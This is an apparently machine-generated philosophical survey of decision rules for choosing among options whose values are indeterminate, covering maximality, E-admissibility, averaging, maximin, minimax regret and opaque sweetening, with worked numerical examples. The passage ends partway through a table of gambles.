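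Bales doesn't take a side. For people who accept hedging, he first considers Ordinal Hedging, which allows every option that no other option indeterminacy-dominates. This is maximality with Bradley's weaker test for beating. In one of his cases, the rule seems to allow too much. Bertha, who is selfish, will enter the same cabinet as Alice in a week. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 go to the person who comes out, or have $50.01 go to each of them. If the person who comes out is Bertha, splitting the money gets her $100.02, two cents more than taking $100 now. If not, it gets her $49.99 less. Ordinal Hedging allows her to split the money because it depends only on the order of the options on each sharpening, not on the size of the differences between them.

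Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility that would treat some middle options better than others. It allows different experts to defend an option against different rivals, but only if their probabilities are within a chosen distance of each other. For the four lives, this distance can be the difference between two experts' weights on enjoyment. M needs one weight of at most one third and another of at least two thirds, so the permitted distance would have to be at least a third. A life at (5.8, 5.8) would be a better compromise, although, like M, it is not best at any single weight. It scores higher than A up to a weight of about 0.47 and higher than B from about 0.53, so a distance of 0.07 would be enough.

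### Tossing a coin between A and B

M has a harder time if the chooser can decide by tossing a coin. Suppose that on each sharpening, the value of a toss is the average of the values of its possible results. A fair toss between A and B then scores

½(3 + 6w) + ½(9 − 6w) = 6

on every weight. The toss is determinately better than M, which always scores 5, so maximality removes M once the toss is one of the options.

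The same method works for other middle options, though the coin may have to be biased. A life at (7, 4) scores 4 + 3w. It is maximal among A, B and itself, since it is slightly better than A at the lowest weights and better than B at the highest, but it is not the best at any weight. A coin that gives a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of B scores 4.5 + 3w, which is half a point more than the life at every weight.

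Walley proved that, under certain conditions, maximality and E-admissibility agree if every random mixture of the options is also available. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the set of probabilities must be convex, meaning it has no gaps, and closed, meaning it includes its edges. The weights from 0.3 to 0.7 meet both conditions. If an option is not best at any of these weights, some mixture of its rivals is better at all of them. An E-admissible option can't lose to a mixture in this way, because at the weight where it is best, no rival scores higher, and so no average of the rivals' scores is higher either.

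The condition about gaps matters for cases like Bertha's, which have only two sharpenings and nothing in between. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and takes a 10 per cent chance of sending $1,000 to the later person, with a 90 per cent chance of $100 now. This gamble is worth $190 to her if she is the later person and $90 if she isn't, so on both sharpenings it is better than splitting the money. But it is best on neither sharpening, and no other mixture is better on both, so maximality allows it and E-admissibility does not. Randomizing therefore makes the two rules agree when there is a continuous range of exchange rates, but need not when the indeterminacy is about who someone is.

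Schervish and colleagues found another exception, for sets of probability functions that have no gaps but are not closed. In their example there are three possible states of the world. One option pays 0.2 in every state, a second pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the others, and a third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. All three have the same expected value if the states have probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. Their set excludes this probability function but includes others arbitrarily close to it. Under every probability function in the set, one of the first two options is better than the third, so the third is not E-admissible. But no mixture of the first two is better than the third throughout the set, so the third is maximal. Adding the missing probability function would make the third option E-admissible without changing which options are maximal.

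The exception arises only when the set includes some of its edge points but not others. Schervish and colleagues prove that the rules also agree when the set includes none of its edge points, provided the options are a finite list and mixtures of its members. The exception probably has little practical importance for vague standards of welfare, since it can hardly matter whether the range includes its endpoint if nobody can say whether the lowest acceptable weight is 0.3 or 0.299.

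Bradley thinks the coin toss doesn't count against M when nobody can actually toss a coin. He asks why it should matter, when people are choosing among certain options, that one of them would be unacceptable if the list were longer. But a coin is nearly always available, so this defence of M will rarely apply. A better defence is that the toss scores 6 only before the coin lands. Afterwards the person has either A or B, a life with a lot of one good and little of the other. If she wanted M because it has some of each, the toss doesn't give her what she wanted. But she would then have to explain why the weights on enjoyment and achievement don't reflect this preference, since M is worse than the toss on every acceptable weighting.

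### What separates the two rules

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the principles on which the two rules differ. He starts with a choice function rather than a set of probabilities. The function takes any finite list of gambles and returns the ones the person does not reject. Rejecting a gamble means being convinced that another on the list is better, in the sense that it would be worth paying some positive price to switch. The person need not know which gamble is better or how high the price could be. De Bock states this idea as a set of conditions and calls the choice functions that meet them Archimedean.

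De Bock then proves that an Archimedean choice function follows maximality for some set of probabilities if and only if it is binary, which means that a person may choose an option from a list exactly when she may choose it over each of the other options taken singly. It follows E-admissibility for some set of probabilities if and only if it is mixing, which means, roughly, that if she would reject an option when mixtures of its rivals are available, she must also reject it when only the rivals are. A choice function that is both binary and mixing maximizes expected value for a single probability function, so anyone who thinks there is more than one sharpening has to give up either binariness or mixing. The results also cover sets of probabilities that are not closed, which earlier work had excluded. Someone who is sure that a coin is biased but unsure which way has such a set, because it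 leaves out a probability of exactly one half.

The binary and mixing principles conflict over M. A person may choose M over A, over B and over B− when each is the only alternative, so under the binary principle she may choose it when all four are available. Under the mixing principle she must reject M even without the coin toss, because she must reject it when the toss is available.

Bradley supports the binary approach with a restaurant example. If someone would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, it seems she should be able to choose it from a menu of all three. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) makes a similar point against E-admissibility. He also notes that maximality permits the preference for known odds that Rinard's rule rules out in the urn example, though this does not bear on weights for enjoyment and achievement.

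Under maximality, the choice between two options can still depend on what else is available. If only A and B− are available, maximality allows both, but adding B rules out B− while leaving A allowed. Bradley doesn't regard this as a fault. One racing car may be faster and another easier to manoeuvre, so which of them wins can depend on what else is on the track.

The reply to the steak example is that it is determinate that some available option is better than M, because "A is better than M or B is better than M" is true on every sharpening. But neither A nor B is determinately better than M. E-admissibility treats the first fact as enough to rule M out, whereas maximality rules M out only if a particular option is determinately better. Elson's two arguments for permitting either A or B each rely on a different one of these facts. The first fact seems more important if the aim is to choose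 the best option, because a person who takes M is certain to miss that aim. The second matters more if the question is whether anyone can point to a better choice she should have made.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Mogensen defends maximality as a plausible rule but admits that its main weakness is that it can permit an act that is not best on any sharpening. Bradley illustrates a different worry with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays slightly more than £1, but only if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the acceptable probabilities include one on which the coin is certain to land heads, the second bet is slightly better on that one, so maximality permits it.

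The second bet is also E-admissible, because it is best on that probability. With only two options, the rules always agree. This matters for the best-known version of the objection, which concerns the long-run effects of charity. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. If those were the only effects, the comparison would be easy.

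But saving lives also affects the size of the population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of technological change, and each of these could make human extinction slightly more or less likely. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million lives. So effects that nobody can measure could outweigh the lives saved directly. Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality permits a donor who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity. Mogensen accepts that he can't prove the set must be this wide and says his case rests largely on intuition.

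E-admissibility gives the same verdict, so the permission comes mainly from the width of the set, though some people will see it as a reason to reject maximality. Under either rule, a narrower set permits the same options or fewer. In the example of the four lives, maximality would rule out M if the acceptable weights ran only from 0.34 to 0.66, because A and B would then score at least 5.04 at every weight.

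Another criticism is that maximality ignores too much of the set. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, an entry in an online forum competition, replies to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues for sets of probabilities and maximality. In his example, a person's probabilities that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk range from 0.45 to 0.65. This range leans towards a pause, but maximality permits the person to support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. It would permit the same three choices if the set contained only 0.45 and 0.65. The note concludes that the person might as well have started with even odds.

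The first part of this criticism is right when scores change at a constant rate across the range, as they do for the four lives. How the lives compare at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 then determines which of them maximality permits. E-admissibility also depends on the weights in between. A life at (6.5, 6.5) would be best only on weights between about 0.42 and 0.58, so E-admissibility would permit it only if some of those weights were acceptable. The comparison with even odds is less convincing. Someone with even odds would be indifferent between supporting and opposing a pause, so any small reason would decide the choice. Under maximality, a small reason may leave both choices permissible, just as a small raise leaves the choice between law and music open.

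The note suggests that a defender could restate maximality as a rule of caution that permits an action only if its most pessimistic plausible case is better than the most optimistic plausible case for every alternative. Taken literally, this rule is Kyburg's Principle III, which would usually permit no action.

Defenders of maximality can also say that rules which permit less need a source for their extra guidance. Mogensen quotes Bradley and Katie Steele's remark that maximality "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". Mogensen considers several alternatives, finds that each does better than maximality in some respects and worse in others, and concludes that maximality can't be ruled out. This modest defence doesn't show that people may choose M.

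Bradley's defence is more modest still. He compares a choice rule to a vegetarian ruling out every dish on a menu that contains meat. The remaining dishes need not be equally good, and the vegetarian may have other reasons for choosing among them. If maximality works like this, it gives people a reason to reject B− but doesn't recommend M. It could then be combined with a further rule that removes M or takes account of how much better one option is than another. This answers the charge that maximality permits too much, but it makes maximality only part of a decision rule. A donor who cares only about doing the most good, and whose set of probabilities doesn't settle which charity does more, would still need a further rule to choose between them.

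## Rules that combine the sharpenings into one ranking

Some further rules give each option a single number based on every sharpening and pick the option with the best number. They leave a choice open only when options tie for the best number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes three prominent rules of this kind for choosing without knowing the true state of the world: averaging, maximin and minimax regret. These rules also work for indeterminate betterness if the sharpenings replace the possible states.

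### Averages, worst scores and regrets

Cardinal Hedging is Bales's version of averaging. If V<sub>S</sub>(O) is the value of option O on sharpening S, the option's overall value is

OV(O) = Σ V<sub>S</sub>(O), summed over all the sharpenings,

and an option is choiceworthy if and only if no other option has a higher overall value. For a continuous range of sharpenings, like the weights in the four lives, an average replaces the sum. In a weighted version, some sharpenings count for more than others.

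Maximin ranks options by their lowest score on any sharpening and chooses the option with the highest such score. An option's regret on a sharpening is how far it scores below the best available option on that sharpening. Minimax regret ranks options by their largest regret on any sharpening and chooses the option for which this is smallest.

| Life | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
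|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| B− | 5.7 | 4.54 | 2.66 |
| M | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |

If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 counts equally, averaging ties A and B at 6 and puts M last, even behind B−. Maximin chooses M, because M never scores below 5. Minimax regret also chooses M, because M is never more than 2.2 points behind the best life, while A and B each trail the other by 2.4 points at one end of the range.

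### What Bertha should do

Maximin and minimax regret, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out. They disagree about the selfish Bertha, who can choose $100 now (Before), $1,000 for the person who later leaves the cabinet (After), or $50.01 for each (Both). Bales measures the value of each option in dollars.

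| Option | If the later person is Bertha | If she is someone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 100.02 | 50.01 | 150.03 |
| After | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Maximin chooses Before, which is worth $100 at worst. Minimax regret chooses After, whose largest regret is $100, compared with $900 for Before and $899.98 for Both. Cardinal Hedging also chooses After.

Bales objects that Ordinal Hedging permits Both, because the rule ignores how little Both gains over Before on one sharpening and how much Both loses on the other. Adding up the values across the sharpenings takes those amounts into account and ranks Both last.

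This doesn't show that Cardinal Hedging is right. Cardinal Hedging also forbids Before, so Bertha must give up a certain $100 for $1,000 that she will not determinately receive. Liberal also rejects Both, because Both is best on neither sharpening, but it lets her choose between Before and After. One can therefore agree with Bales about Both without adding up values across sharpenings.

Cardinal Hedging does sometimes select a middle option, as it is meant to. Suppose Bertha could also take $60 now and have $890 go to the later person. This option would be worth $950 on one sharpening and $60 on the other. It is not the best option on either sharpening, but its two values add up to $1,010, the highest total of any option.

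### Choosing a life that is never best

Averaging can't select a middle option in this way among the four lives. Each life's score changes at a constant rate as the weight on enjoyment rises, so its average over any spread of weights equals its score at the average weight. That average weight must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the life with the highest average is best on at least one sharpening.

This affects how much choosing M, which is best on no sharpening, counts against maximin and minimax regret. Defenders of hedging can cite Frank Jackson's doctor, who rightly prescribes a drug that will partly relieve a skin complaint because she can't tell which of two other drugs would cure it and which would kill the patient.

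But partial relief is the right choice because its average value is high. However much each weight counts, either A or B always has an average at least one point higher than M's. Someone who treats indeterminacy exactly like uncertainty therefore has no reason to choose M, unless she is so cautious that she would give up as much as 2.2 points on some sharpenings to gain 0.2 on others.

Maximin has the same feature when the sharpenings are probabilities. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin, it selects the bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20 and 80 per cent, has an expected payoff of 2.4 either way. The fair toss between A and B is also better than M on every weight, and its largest regret is only 1.2. Neither rule therefore selects M once the toss is available.

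Williams also rejects some coin tosses. Alpha might let a coin decide between the investment and the party, with a small bonus for tossing it. On Williams's figures, if Alpha is Omega, the toss is worth 56 and investing is worth 100; if not, the toss is worth −94 and the party is worth −90. The toss is not the best option on either sharpening, so Alpha should not toss the coin. The abstract of Williams's paper calls results like this "anti-hedging predictions".

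The case for M also depends heavily on the most extreme weights. If the acceptable weights ran only from 0.34 to 0.66, A and B would each have a worst score of 5.04 and a largest regret of 1.92, while M's largest regret would be 1.96. Both rules would then switch from M to A and B, which they rejected under the wider range. E-admissibility and maximality never readmit a rejected option when the range narrows.

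Minimax regret has a further problem, because an option's regret depends on which other options are available. If only A and M are available, A's largest regret is 0.2 and M's is 2.2, so the rule selects A. It also selects B when only B and M are available, but it selects M when all three are.

### Comparing scores across sharpenings

All three rules compare a score on one sharpening with a score on another, which requires a common scale. Suppose for simplicity that the only acceptable weights on enjoyment are 0.3 and 0.7. A scores 4.8 and 7.2, B scores 7.2 and 4.8, and each totals 12. Doubling every score on the first sharpening changes neither its ranking of the lives nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

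| Life | w = 0.3, doubled | w = 0.7 | Sum | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 14.4 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| B− | 13.72 | 4.54 | 18.26 | 4.54 | 2.66 |
| M | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 4.4 |

The tie under averaging becomes a win for B. Maximin switches from M to A, and minimax regret switches from M to B. E-admissibility and maximality give the same verdicts as before, because they compare options only within a single sharpening. Maximin is even more sensitive than averaging and minimax regret, because adding 3 points to every score on the first sharpening would also make it choose A, but would leave the other two rules' original rankings unchanged.

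Ordinary choices of unit have effects similar to those of doubling. We could measure a life's value in units of enjoyment, counting enjoyment at face value and converting achievement into enjoyment at each acceptable rate. A then averages about 13.1 over the two sharpenings and B about 15.4, so B wins. If we use units of achievement instead, the two averages are swapped and A wins, even though both units rank the options the same way on each sharpening.

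A defender of averaging could fix the scale by choosing two reference points. If each sharpening gives the best available life 1 and the worst 0, B beats A by about 1.1 to 1. B wins only because B− is on the list and, as the worst life at the higher weight, scores 0 there in place of B. Without B−, A and B tie. It seems wrong that a life nobody should choose could break the tie.

Reference points that don't depend on the list work better. If enjoyment and achievement both run from 0 to 10, one can give a life with none of either a score of 0 and a life with the most of both a score of 10 on every sharpening. This yields the original scores. But it assumes that the gap between the worst and best possible lives is the same on every sharpening, and the vague concept of a good life may not determine whether it is.

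The objection is weaker in Bertha's case. Her two sharpenings disagree about who receives the money, not about what a dollar is worth to her, so it is natural to use the same scale for both. Bales leaves the general question open. He says that anyone who accepts Cardinal Hedging must explain how to calculate an option's value on a sharpening, how choices reveal that value, and how it relates to the utilities of ordinary decision theory.

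### How much each sharpening should count

Averaging also requires deciding how much weight to give each sharpening. Equal weights are the obvious starting point, since each sharpening is acceptable, and Bales suggests that neutrality could justify them. But he also describes two versions of Alice's case, in both of which it is indeterminate whether the person who leaves the cabinet is Alice. That person is extremely similar to Alice in the first version and less similar in the second, so the sharpening on which she is Alice should arguably get more weight in the first.

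Such figures could come from theories of vagueness on which a statement's degree of truth is the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true. Williams describes this idea, although he doesn't propose it for this purpose. If "the later person is Alice" is true to degree 0.8, the sharpenings on which she is Alice could count for 80 per cent of the total.

A proportion of sharpenings is well defined only if there is a correct way to count them, and for a continuous range there may be several. Counting each weight on enjoyment from 0.3 to 0.7 equally gives a tie between A and B. The same range can also be described by how much achievement a unit of enjoyment is worth, which runs from about 0.43 to 2.33. Counting each of these rates equally raises the average weight on enjoyment to about 0.56, and A wins by about 6.33 to 5.67. If the range is described by how much enjoyment a unit of achievement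 is worth, and those rates are counted equally, B wins by the same margin.

Averaging replaces vagueness about the exchange rate with a precise decision about how much each exchange rate counts. Someone who finds one such decision as arbitrary as another could accept a range of them. But if the resulting average weights lie on both sides of 0.5, A is best on some and B on others, so it is still unsettled which she should choose.

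### Whether a single winner misdescribes the case

If averaging ranks A and B equally, and B is then improved very slightly, averaging requires choosing B. It also requires choosing A over B−, although the two lives are incommensurate. So it treats A and B as equally good, which the small-improvement test shows they are not. Williams makes the same point about gifts to arts and homeless charities. If two gifts have equal expected value, an extra penny would decide between them, but the donor would be just as torn.

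A defender can reply that the average is a guide to choice and not a measure of which life is better. Jackson's doctor doesn't know which drug is best but knows which one to prescribe. Similarly, it could be indeterminate which life is better but clear which one to choose. This reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a chooser who was free to take either life should lose that freedom after a tiny improvement to one of them.

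The reply also needs a reason to treat indeterminacy like uncertainty. Williams compares Alpha's cabinet with one that gives her an even chance of surviving and otherwise produces someone who is definitely not her. With the second cabinet, investing has an expected utility of 0 and the party −40, so she should invest. With the original cabinet the four utilities are the same, but Williams thinks there is no rule for combining them. Cardinal Hedging is such a rule, so it needs a justification.

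One answer is Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, which holds that even the vaguest words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If so, there would be one correct exchange rate, and averaging would be ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Accepting the theory means rejecting supervaluationism. Williams also observes that wondering, gathering evidence and hoping make sense when one is uncertain but seem out of place when one knows there is no fact to discover.

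Even if vagueness is ignorance, averaging may not follow. Williams thinks people should take account of their uncertainty about facts but not about values. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 otherwise, and an alternative is worth 0.8. If someone's uncertainty is factual and she thinks both possibilities equally likely, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and she should take the alternative. If her uncertainty is about values, the expected value is either 1 or 0, and she can't tell which. Williams is inclined to think that, on Williamson's theory, vagueness in moral rules should be treated as factual uncertainty, but he knows of no compelling argument for this.

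Economists face a related problem when they measure people's welfare by those people's preferences. Someone may prefer a small flat near work one day and a large flat near the countryside the next. Many behavioural economists respond with "preference purification", which assigns her the consistent preferences she would supposedly have if she were rational and treats her departures from them as mistakes. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this method fails for "fuzzy" people, whose attitudes are vague or indeterminate. Thoma grants that such people ought to make their preferences precise. But it doesn't follow that one precise ranking already measures their welfare, because the theory of rationality and their existing attitudes may leave open which precise preferences they should adopt.

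The error might lead an economist with a purified ranking to try to steer the person towards one of the two flats, even if she loses nothing by switching between them and so isn't acting against her own interests. Thoma adds that economists may fill the gap with their own values, for example by assuming that people really prefer the healthier of two foods.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reaches a similar result for groups. It represents each person by a set of utility functions and treats one prospect as at least as good as another for that person only if every function in the set agrees. If everyone has the same set, two principles that require a social planner to respect individuals' preferences imply that the planner must have that set too. Suppose everyone accepts all the weights from 0.3 to 0.7. A planner who averages them will rank A above B−, which nobody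 in the group does.

Thoma thinks economists can respond to these arguments in two ways. They can use methods that leave some welfare comparisons indeterminate, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's framework does when a person's preferences vary with context and no clear mistake explains the variation. Or they can make the ranking precise on grounds that go beyond the person's own attitudes, as long as they do so openly and under democratic control. Averaging could be acceptable on those terms, but it would no longer measure only what is good for people by their own standards.

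### Bringing in a second criterion

Someone can reach a definite choice without combining the sharpenings into one number by using what Anders Herlitz, in his chapter of the collection by Andersson and Herlitz, calls a two-step model. The first step keeps only the E-admissible options, and the second picks whichever of these does best on a different criterion. Herlitz notes that Norman Daniels takes this approach to health policy. When the principles for ranking policies don't settle which is best, Daniels would have policymakers rank them by criteria that come out of deliberation.

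Herlitz illustrates the danger with three wines. A Chablis is more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, but a Bordeaux is neither determinately more nor determinately less enjoyable than either. The second criterion is how environmentally friendly the production is, and the Pinot Grigio ranks first, the Bordeaux second and the Chablis third. If all three are available, the first step removes the Pinot Grigio and the second selects the Bordeaux. If the Chablis is sold out, the first step removes nothing and the second selects the Pinot Grigio. The drinker switches from the Bordeaux to the Pinot Grigio because a wine she wasn't going to choose is unavailable.

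This violates basic contraction consistency, the principle that an option permissible on a longer list is also permissible on any shorter list that includes it. Herlitz (2019) shows that two-step models in general risk violating this principle. Using the second criterion to settle each pair of wines separately is no better, because it produces a cycle in which the Pinot Grigio beats the Bordeaux, the Bordeaux beats the Chablis, and the Chablis beats the Pinot Grigio.

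Levi's rule, which chooses the E-admissible option whose worst result is least bad, has the same fault. When all four lives are available, it removes M and permits A and B, whose worst scores are equal. When only A and M are available, both are E-admissible and M has the better worst score, so the rule forbids A. Minimax regret also violates the principle, since it chooses M from the full list but not when A is the only alternative. Averaging on a fixed scale satisfies the principle, because removing other options doesn't change an option's average.

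Herlitz's remedy is to restrict the second criterion to acceptable sharpenings of the first. The drinker could decide that light, refreshing wines are more enjoyable than rich ones, or the reverse, but could not use the environment to settle the choice. For the four lives, the second criterion would have to be a weight from 0.3 to 0.7. A person who settled on 0.6 would choose A over both B and B−, whatever other options were available.

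This restores consistency but makes the first step redundant, because any life that is best on an acceptable weight has already passed it. The proposal then amounts to adopting one sharpening, perhaps at will, and following it. It also excludes the kind of consideration that made a second criterion attractive. A drinker who cares about the environment could include it in the original comparison, alongside enjoyment. She would then have to accept that a large enough environmental benefit could outweigh a determinate difference in enjoyment, so the Pinot Grigio might sometimes be a reasonable choice even with the Chablis on the list.

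## Choosing between gambles

When the chooser doesn't know which life each option would bring, people who accept the same sharpenings can still disagree about what she should do. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either became slightly better. Suppose a coin toss decides which item goes into which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. Philosophers disagree about whether she has to take the box with the dollar, a puzzle they call opaque sweetening.

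The same puzzle arises for the lives if we add A−, a soured version of A at (8.6, 2.8) with a score of 2.8 + 5.8w. A is determinately better than A−, just as B is determinately better than B−. We can then compare two gambles on one toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Average score on weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | ½(3 + 6w) + ½(9 − 6w) = 6 |
| Gamble 2 | B− | A− | ½(8.6 − 5.8w) + ½(2.8 + 5.8w) = 5.7 |

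If the coin lands heads, she will have chosen between A and B−, and if it lands tails, between B and A−. Both pairs are incommensurate, so gamble 1 can't bring her a determinately better life than gamble 2 would have, even though it scores 0.3 more on every weight.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) set out the two principles that conflict here. A "state" is a way the world might turn out, such as heads or tails.

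- **Stochastic Dominance.** A rational person prefers gamble G to gamble G′ if two conditions hold. For every possible outcome of either gamble, G is at least as likely as G′ to yield something she likes at least as much. For some outcome, G is more likely to do so.
- **Statewise Maximality.** If a person may rationally have preferences on which the outcome of G is not preferred to the outcome of G′ in any state, she may rationally not prefer G to G′.

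Suppose she prefers one life to another only when it is determinately better. Gamble 1 gives her an even chance of a life at least as good as A, and gamble 2 gives her no chance of one. The same is true for lives at least as good as B. The two gambles give her equal chances of a life at least as good as A−, and equal chances of a life at least as good as B−. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires her to prefer gamble 1, while Statewise Maximality allows her not to.

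Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which agrees with Stochastic Dominance. Prospectism permits an option if and only if that option has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the person's preferences. A coherent completion fills in the gaps in her preferences and keeps every preference she already has. If the completions are the weights from 0.3 to 0.7, prospectism is E-admissibility applied to gambles, and it forbids gamble 2.

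### The case for judging gambles state by state

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think that she may take gamble 2. They call an action competitive if its result is no worse than that of any alternative in every state. Their principle, Competitiveness, makes every competitive action permissible, provided that the choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. (Someone who hears an air-raid siren can't argue that he will either die or survive, so he may as well skip the uncomfortable shelter.)

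They support the principle by analogy with ordinary dominance. Suppose one option gives A for certain and another gives A− on heads and B on tails. They think a rational person must take the first, which is better on heads and no worse on tails. Ordinary dominance can't explain this, because A and B are incommensurate. A stronger version of Competitiveness can, since it requires a competitive action whenever some available actions aren't competitive.

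But the verdict is doubtful in the case of the lives. At a weight of 0.3, A scores 4.8 and the gamble averages 5.87, so someone who cares a lot about achievement has a good reason to gamble. The stronger principle also ranks some gambles in a cycle, as Francis and Gustafsson show for a closely related principle. One example has three equally likely states and three gambles.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
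|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A− |
| Second | A− | A | B |
| Third | B | A− | A |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1 and no worse elsewhere. The second has the same advantage over the third in state 2, and the third has it over the first in state 3. The principle would require her to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, although all three offer the same lives with the same chances. Competitiveness doesn't require these preferences, but the stronger principle can no longer be used to support it.

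A second argument starts from what decision theory is for. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, imagines a donor who can pay for 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or start an arts programme in a poor school. The two are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other to the west, and she has forgotten which is which. If she drives east, she can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every way of valuing the outcomes gives driving east the higher expected value, because the lift adds something whichever charity is there. Schoenfield argues that the donor may still drive west:

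1. If someone is certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, she may take either. (This is half of a principle called LINK. The other half requires her to take an option that she is certain will bring about more value.)
2. The donor is certain of this, because the charities are on a par and the lift is too small to change that.
3. So she may drive west, and any theory that requires whatever all the value functions favour is false.

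Schoenfield defends the first premise by arguing that people want value, and that expected value matters only as a guide to it. A doctor who knows that spinach is no healthier than kale, but still insists on spinach, is no longer basing the advice on health. Schoenfield uses the phrase "expected-value fetish" to criticize theories that violate LINK.

The argument from full information is similar, and Francis and Gustafsson think it is the best argument for Statewise Maximality. Its first premise is that the chooser can be certain she would not prefer gamble 1 if she knew how the coin had landed. Its second is that if she can be certain of this, she may lack the preference now. Francis and Gustafsson accept the first premise, assuming that learning how the coin landed needn't change her preferences among the lives, but they reject the second.

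The second premise can't be defended by saying that people may always defer to their better-informed selves, because sometimes they shouldn't. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and A− on tails, and another gives the reverse. Someone choosing between them should be indifferent now, even though she knows her informed self won't be. Limiting deference to matters that decide what to do doesn't solve the problem. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would rather have placed one of the bets, but not betting can still be right. A defender of the premise has to explain why people may defer about the lack of a preference but not in these two cases.

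The other defence is that gambles matter only because of their final outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but think that this favours gamble 1. In their view, enjoyment and achievement make a life good, and gamble 1 offers 6 units of each on average, against 5.7 for gamble 2. They say that their opponents have a fetish of their own, for whether one outcome is better than another overall. Schoenfield could answer that nobody who takes gamble 1 gets a life with 6 units of each, because the outcome is always either A or B.

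Hare also developed the state-by-state side into a full theory, deferentialism, but eventually rejected it. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds the basic idea of deferentialism, that one may defer to one's better-informed self, to be very well motivated. Deferentialism lets the chooser use a different completion in each state. She can use a weight of 0.3 for heads, where B− beats A by 6.86 to 4.8, and 0.7 for tails, where A− beats B by the same scores, so Gamble 2 ranks higher.

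Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* shows that deferentialism causes problems even for choices that involve no incommensurateness. Suppose someone with life M can toss a coin that adds two units of enjoyment on heads and removes one on tails. Her achievement stays the same, so all the possible lives are ranked. Deferentialism still lets her refuse the toss, however little she minds risk, because she may give the gain a weight of 0.3 and the loss a weight of 0.7, which turns an expected gain into an expected loss of 0.05.

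### The case for judging gambles by their chances

Hare gives two arguments for taking the dollar. First, the chooser knows of a reason to take the right-hand box (the dollar) and of no reason to take the left-hand one instead. Second, if there were only one box, which she could take with or without a dollar, she would obviously have to take the dollar. The two-box game offers the same prizes with the same chances, so if only the chances matter, she has to take the dollar there too.

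Bales and colleagues reply to the first argument with the case of a woman whose house has burned down. She must choose between two boxes. Each has an even chance of containing a voucher for a suit shop, and otherwise contains one for a casual clothes shop. Each also has an even chance of containing a suit, and the right-hand box has an extra dollar. Only the left-hand box can contain both the suit and the casual voucher, which she wants far more than anything else. She should take the left-hand box, although each item counted separately favours the right-hand box or neither. This shows that reasons don't always add up item by item. Prospectism can handle the case because it assigns utilities to whole outcomes, and so can take the combination into account.

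Bales and colleagues reply to the second argument by changing the odds. If the roll of a die gives one item a one in six chance of being in the box, the chooser should still take the dollar in the one-box game. In the two-box game the chances of the prizes now differ, and prospectism permits either box. Bales and colleagues find this difference between the games surprising, and object that prospectism requires taking the dollar in the two-box game only when the odds are exactly even. That is true if the completions can differ without limit in how they compare A with B. But with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, gamble 1 is still determinately better when the chance of heads is between about 44 and 56 per cent. Outside that range, one gamble is much more likely than the other to bring a life of achievement, and how much that is worth depends on the weight.

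Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends Stochastic Dominance for outcomes that can't be compared. Bader observes that state-by-state reasoning fails when the choice affects the probabilities, as with the air-raid shelter. He suggests that when such reasoning does work, it is because the chances are equal, and that the outcomes being compared need not occur in the same state.

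Francis and Gustafsson rely on transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets a chooser ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, rather than simply assuming that only chances matter. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between two lives if she doesn't mind which of them she gets on heads and which on tails. Add a life C at (2, 2), which is worse than both A and B in both respects. Since C is fully comparable with A and with B, she should be coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C. Now take four gambles on three equally likely states.

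| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | B | C |
| Q | C | B | A |
| R | B | C | A |
| S | B | A | C |

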